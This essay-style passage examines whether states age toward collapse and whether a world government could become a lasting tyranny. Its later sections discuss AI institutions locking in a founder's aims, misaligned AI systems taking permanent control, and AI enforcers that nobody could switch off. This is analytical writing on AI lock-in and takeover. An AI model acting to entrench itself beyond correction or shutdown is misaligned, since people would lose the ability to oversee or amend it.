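Scheffer, van Nes and colleagues (2023), in *The vulnerability of aging states*, studied how a state's risk of ending changes as it ages. They compiled the lifespans of 324 states that existed between 2000 BC and AD 1800 and checked the results against 291 political units in Seshat, a separate historical database.

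They used survival analysis, a method that medical researchers use to study death. Here it measures what share of the states that reach a given age end soon afterwards. An earlier study of 42 empires had found that age made no difference, so an empire that had lasted 200 years was no more likely to end in the next year than one founded the year before. But in the larger samples, the risk rose steeply over about the first two centuries and then roughly levelled off.

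States therefore age differently from people. As Washington State University's *Aging societies more vulnerable to collapse* (2023) explains, a person's risk of dying doubles every six or seven years, so hardly anyone lives past 100, whereas a state's risk of collapse levels off, which lets a few states last much longer than usual. Resilience's headline *States have a shelf life of about 200 years* (2024) is misleading, because 200 years is roughly when the risk stops rising, not a limit on how long states can last.

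The pattern remained when the researchers left out dynasties, which often end in family disputes. But Luke Kemp, one of the researchers, points out in the BBC's *Why societies grow more fragile and vulnerable to collapse as time passes* (2025) that the end of a state might mean a coup or, as in Mycenaean Greece, the loss of government and writing. He isn't sure whether today's world system follows the same pattern.

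Kemp (2024) notes that *The Mortality of States (MOROS) Dataset* is also limited because it gives dates but not the reasons each state ended. He excluded 30 political units because their dates were too uncertain or they might not count as states. One was the Papal States, which lasted for more than a thousand years.

A constant risk still makes permanence unlikely. At 0.5 per cent a year, a state that is already old has only about a 0.7 per cent chance of lasting another thousand years. For Caplan's estimate of a 25 per cent chance of lasting totalitarianism in a world with one country to be right, the government would have to be far more durable. Even if every world state became totalitarian immediately, its annual risk of falling could average no more than about 0.14 per cent. If only half became totalitarian, the limit would be about 0.07 per cent.

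Caplan can answer that no state in the sample ruled the world. *Retrodicting the rise, spread, and fall of large-scale states* describes a computer simulation of the premodern Old World in which growing neighbours annex about 70 per cent of states, and the rest collapse from within. The largest empires have few neighbours strong enough to invade them, but they all eventually collapse from within.

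The simulation assumes that the elite of a farming society keeps growing until there are too few good positions for its members, which leads to a crisis. The collapse of the largest empires follows mostly from that assumption, which may not hold for a modern economy. In another model, *Apparent Strength Conceals Instability*, growing inequality between factions causes internal collapse. Together, the models show that a government without foreign enemies could still fall, but not how often a real one would.

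### How a government could rot without falling

Hanson fears that a world government would grow rigid and decay, while Caplan fears that it would become a permanent tyranny. Both can be right if the government loses competence but keeps its hold on power. Otherwise the two fears seem to conflict, because a decaying government should eventually fall.

A government loses power when somebody stronger challenges it, so its hold on power depends on its strength relative to its strongest opponent's. Suppose it begins twice as strong as a foreign rival, then weakens by 0.5 per cent a year while the rival grows by 0.5 per cent. The rival overtakes it after about 69 years. Now suppose the government rules the world and its strongest opponents are rebels with a tenth of its strength. The rebels overtake it after about 460 years if their strength stays the same, but never do if they weaken as fast as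 the government.

With no rival state, a stagnant world government could become poorer and less competent for centuries and still be the strongest force on Earth, unless its army and police weakened faster than its opposition. A breakaway province could become such a rival, so a world government that feared for its survival would have strong reasons to prevent secession.

To test this explanation, researchers would need to know why states ended and how strong their neighbours were. If badly governed states lasted much longer when they had no strong neighbours, that would strongly support Caplan's argument. Researchers would also need to measure whether armies and secret police decay as quickly as the rest of a government.

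Tokugawa Japan, which Armstrong suggested studying, fits the explanation. Its rulers held power from 1603 to 1868 and kept the country largely isolated for most of that time. According to *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), a study of whether advanced AI could make institutions permanent, Japan almost completely suppressed guns until an American fleet arrived in 1853 and gave it a reason to rearm. The regime fell fifteen years later. But this is only one case, and the Tokugawa government wasn't totalitarian.

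Chinese history suggests another way for both men to be right. Over the past two thousand years, dynasties decayed and fell, seldom lasting much more than 300 years, yet rule by an emperor survived until 1912. A series of world tyrannies, each lasting two centuries, might be nearly as bad as a single permanent one. But Stalin and Mao had milder successors, which gives some reason to hope that later tyrannies would be less harsh.

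Removing opponents at home can also help a regime last. *Political science meets physical science* describes research by Steven Levitsky and Lucan Way on autocracies that began in revolution, such as communist regimes and Iran. Their revolutions united the new elite, destroyed rival elites and left society too fragmented to organize resistance. Even with foreign enemies, these governments survived for decades, though not for millennia.

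### Whether AI could enforce a founder's aims

*AGI and Lock-in* examines in more detail Stephen Clare's suggestion that a dictator could leave AI in charge instead of an heir. It defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular person. It argues that if most of the world's economic and military powers agreed to set up an institution run by AGI, that institution could pursue almost any fixed set of aims for millions of years, and perhaps trillions. The paper argues that this is feasible but doesn't predict that anyone will do it.

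The study reviews why governments have changed in the past. A world institution would have no foreign enemies. AI soldiers and officials that shared its aims would have no reason to join a coup, and an economy full of them could cheaply watch and outnumber any rebels. AI systems also don't have to die. Sandberg calculated that ending ageing would keep the average human dictator in power only four years longer, but an AI institution would remove several causes of change at once.

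The institution could preserve its founder's wishes by storing AI minds that understood them in detail and could apply them to situations the founder never imagined. It could keep copies in many places and let them vote. If each copy independently has a 1 per cent chance of misjudging a case, a majority of three copies is wrong about 3 times in 10,000, and a majority of five about once in 100,000.

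However, the copies might all make the same mistake. If there is a 1-in-1,000 chance that they all share a flaw, adding more copies cannot reduce the chance of error below that. The study suggests consulting a freshly reset copy, whose aims have had no time to drift, and testing copies that have learned different things against one another. A very cautious institution could also forbid philosophical arguments that might change its systems' values. The study describes drift as the least certain part of its case, because nobody can list every possible cause of it.

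Nobody yet knows how to give an advanced AI system exactly the aims its makers intend, either. That is an obstacle to a would-be founder, but according to the study, AI systems with the wrong aims could take control permanently if people keep building more capable systems without solving the problem.

Hanson's point that software rots raises another difficulty, because resetting an AI system would restore its old aims without adapting it to a changed world. A world institution could avoid this problem by stopping the world from changing. The study gives especially high confidence to stability on Earth for millions of years because a government that gives up growth and new technology has much less to adapt to. Caplan expected a world tyranny to choose stagnation for a similar reason.

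Keeping many governments independent might not prevent lasting tyranny. Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone* suggests that defence could become permanently easier than attack, especially if people settle other star systems. Whoever first held a system might then keep it for ever. Under a tyrant, its people would have no more hope of outside rescue than if that tyrant ruled everything, although neighbouring systems could stay free.

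### Treaties, federations and the right to leave

The objections to a world state apply much less to a body with one task and no army. Somin accepts narrow agreements such as the Montreal Protocol, and he points out that some cooperation needs no global body. For example, the United States could automatically accept medicines that trusted foreign regulators have approved. If a narrow institution deteriorates, its members can replace it because they are still independent, just as states replaced the failed League of Nations with the United Nations. Somin worries that stronger institutions might gradually become a world state in all but name, and that voters would be slow to notice.

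Weak institutions have trouble with states that refuse to cooperate. The Non-Proliferation Treaty lets a country withdraw with three months' notice. North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a nuclear bomb in 2006. *The Resurgent Idea of World Government* quotes the political scientist Alexander Wendt, who thinks the key problem for any loose system is violence by a great power that ignores the rules. Even the European Union could not stop Britain, then a member, from joining the invasion of Iraq.

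A federation could promise its members the right to leave, but they need to be able to use it. The Soviet constitution gave each republic the right to secede, but that right was worthless under Stalin. Britain could leave the European Union partly because the union had no army to stop it. Members with enough military power to make secession credible also have enough to fight one another. If the federation takes that power away, it can prevent war, but members then have to trust it to let them leave.

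One compromise would let members leave the federation's taxes, courts and trade rules but not its inspections for weapons of mass destruction. That would preserve most of the competition the economists value and prevent a country from escaping the weapons ban by leaving. The danger would depend on who enforced the inspections. Hughes recalled a proposal to back the inspectors in Iraq with 50,000 international troops, perhaps from NATO. Governments that lend troops can take them home if the inspectors abuse their authority, but they can also refuse to send them against a great power. The standing UN army that Hughes preferred would be more reliable but much harder to disband.

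*AGI and Lock-in* suggests that countries could one day jointly build and arm AI systems to enforce a compromise. Countries that distrust one another might accept this more readily than an army under a foreign general. But if no member could switch the systems off, they would come close to being a singleton in Bostrom's sense, even if they enforced only one treaty. A badly drafted treaty might then be impossible to correct. The designers could let members amend the treaty by vote, but that would work only if the AI systems continued to obey the result.
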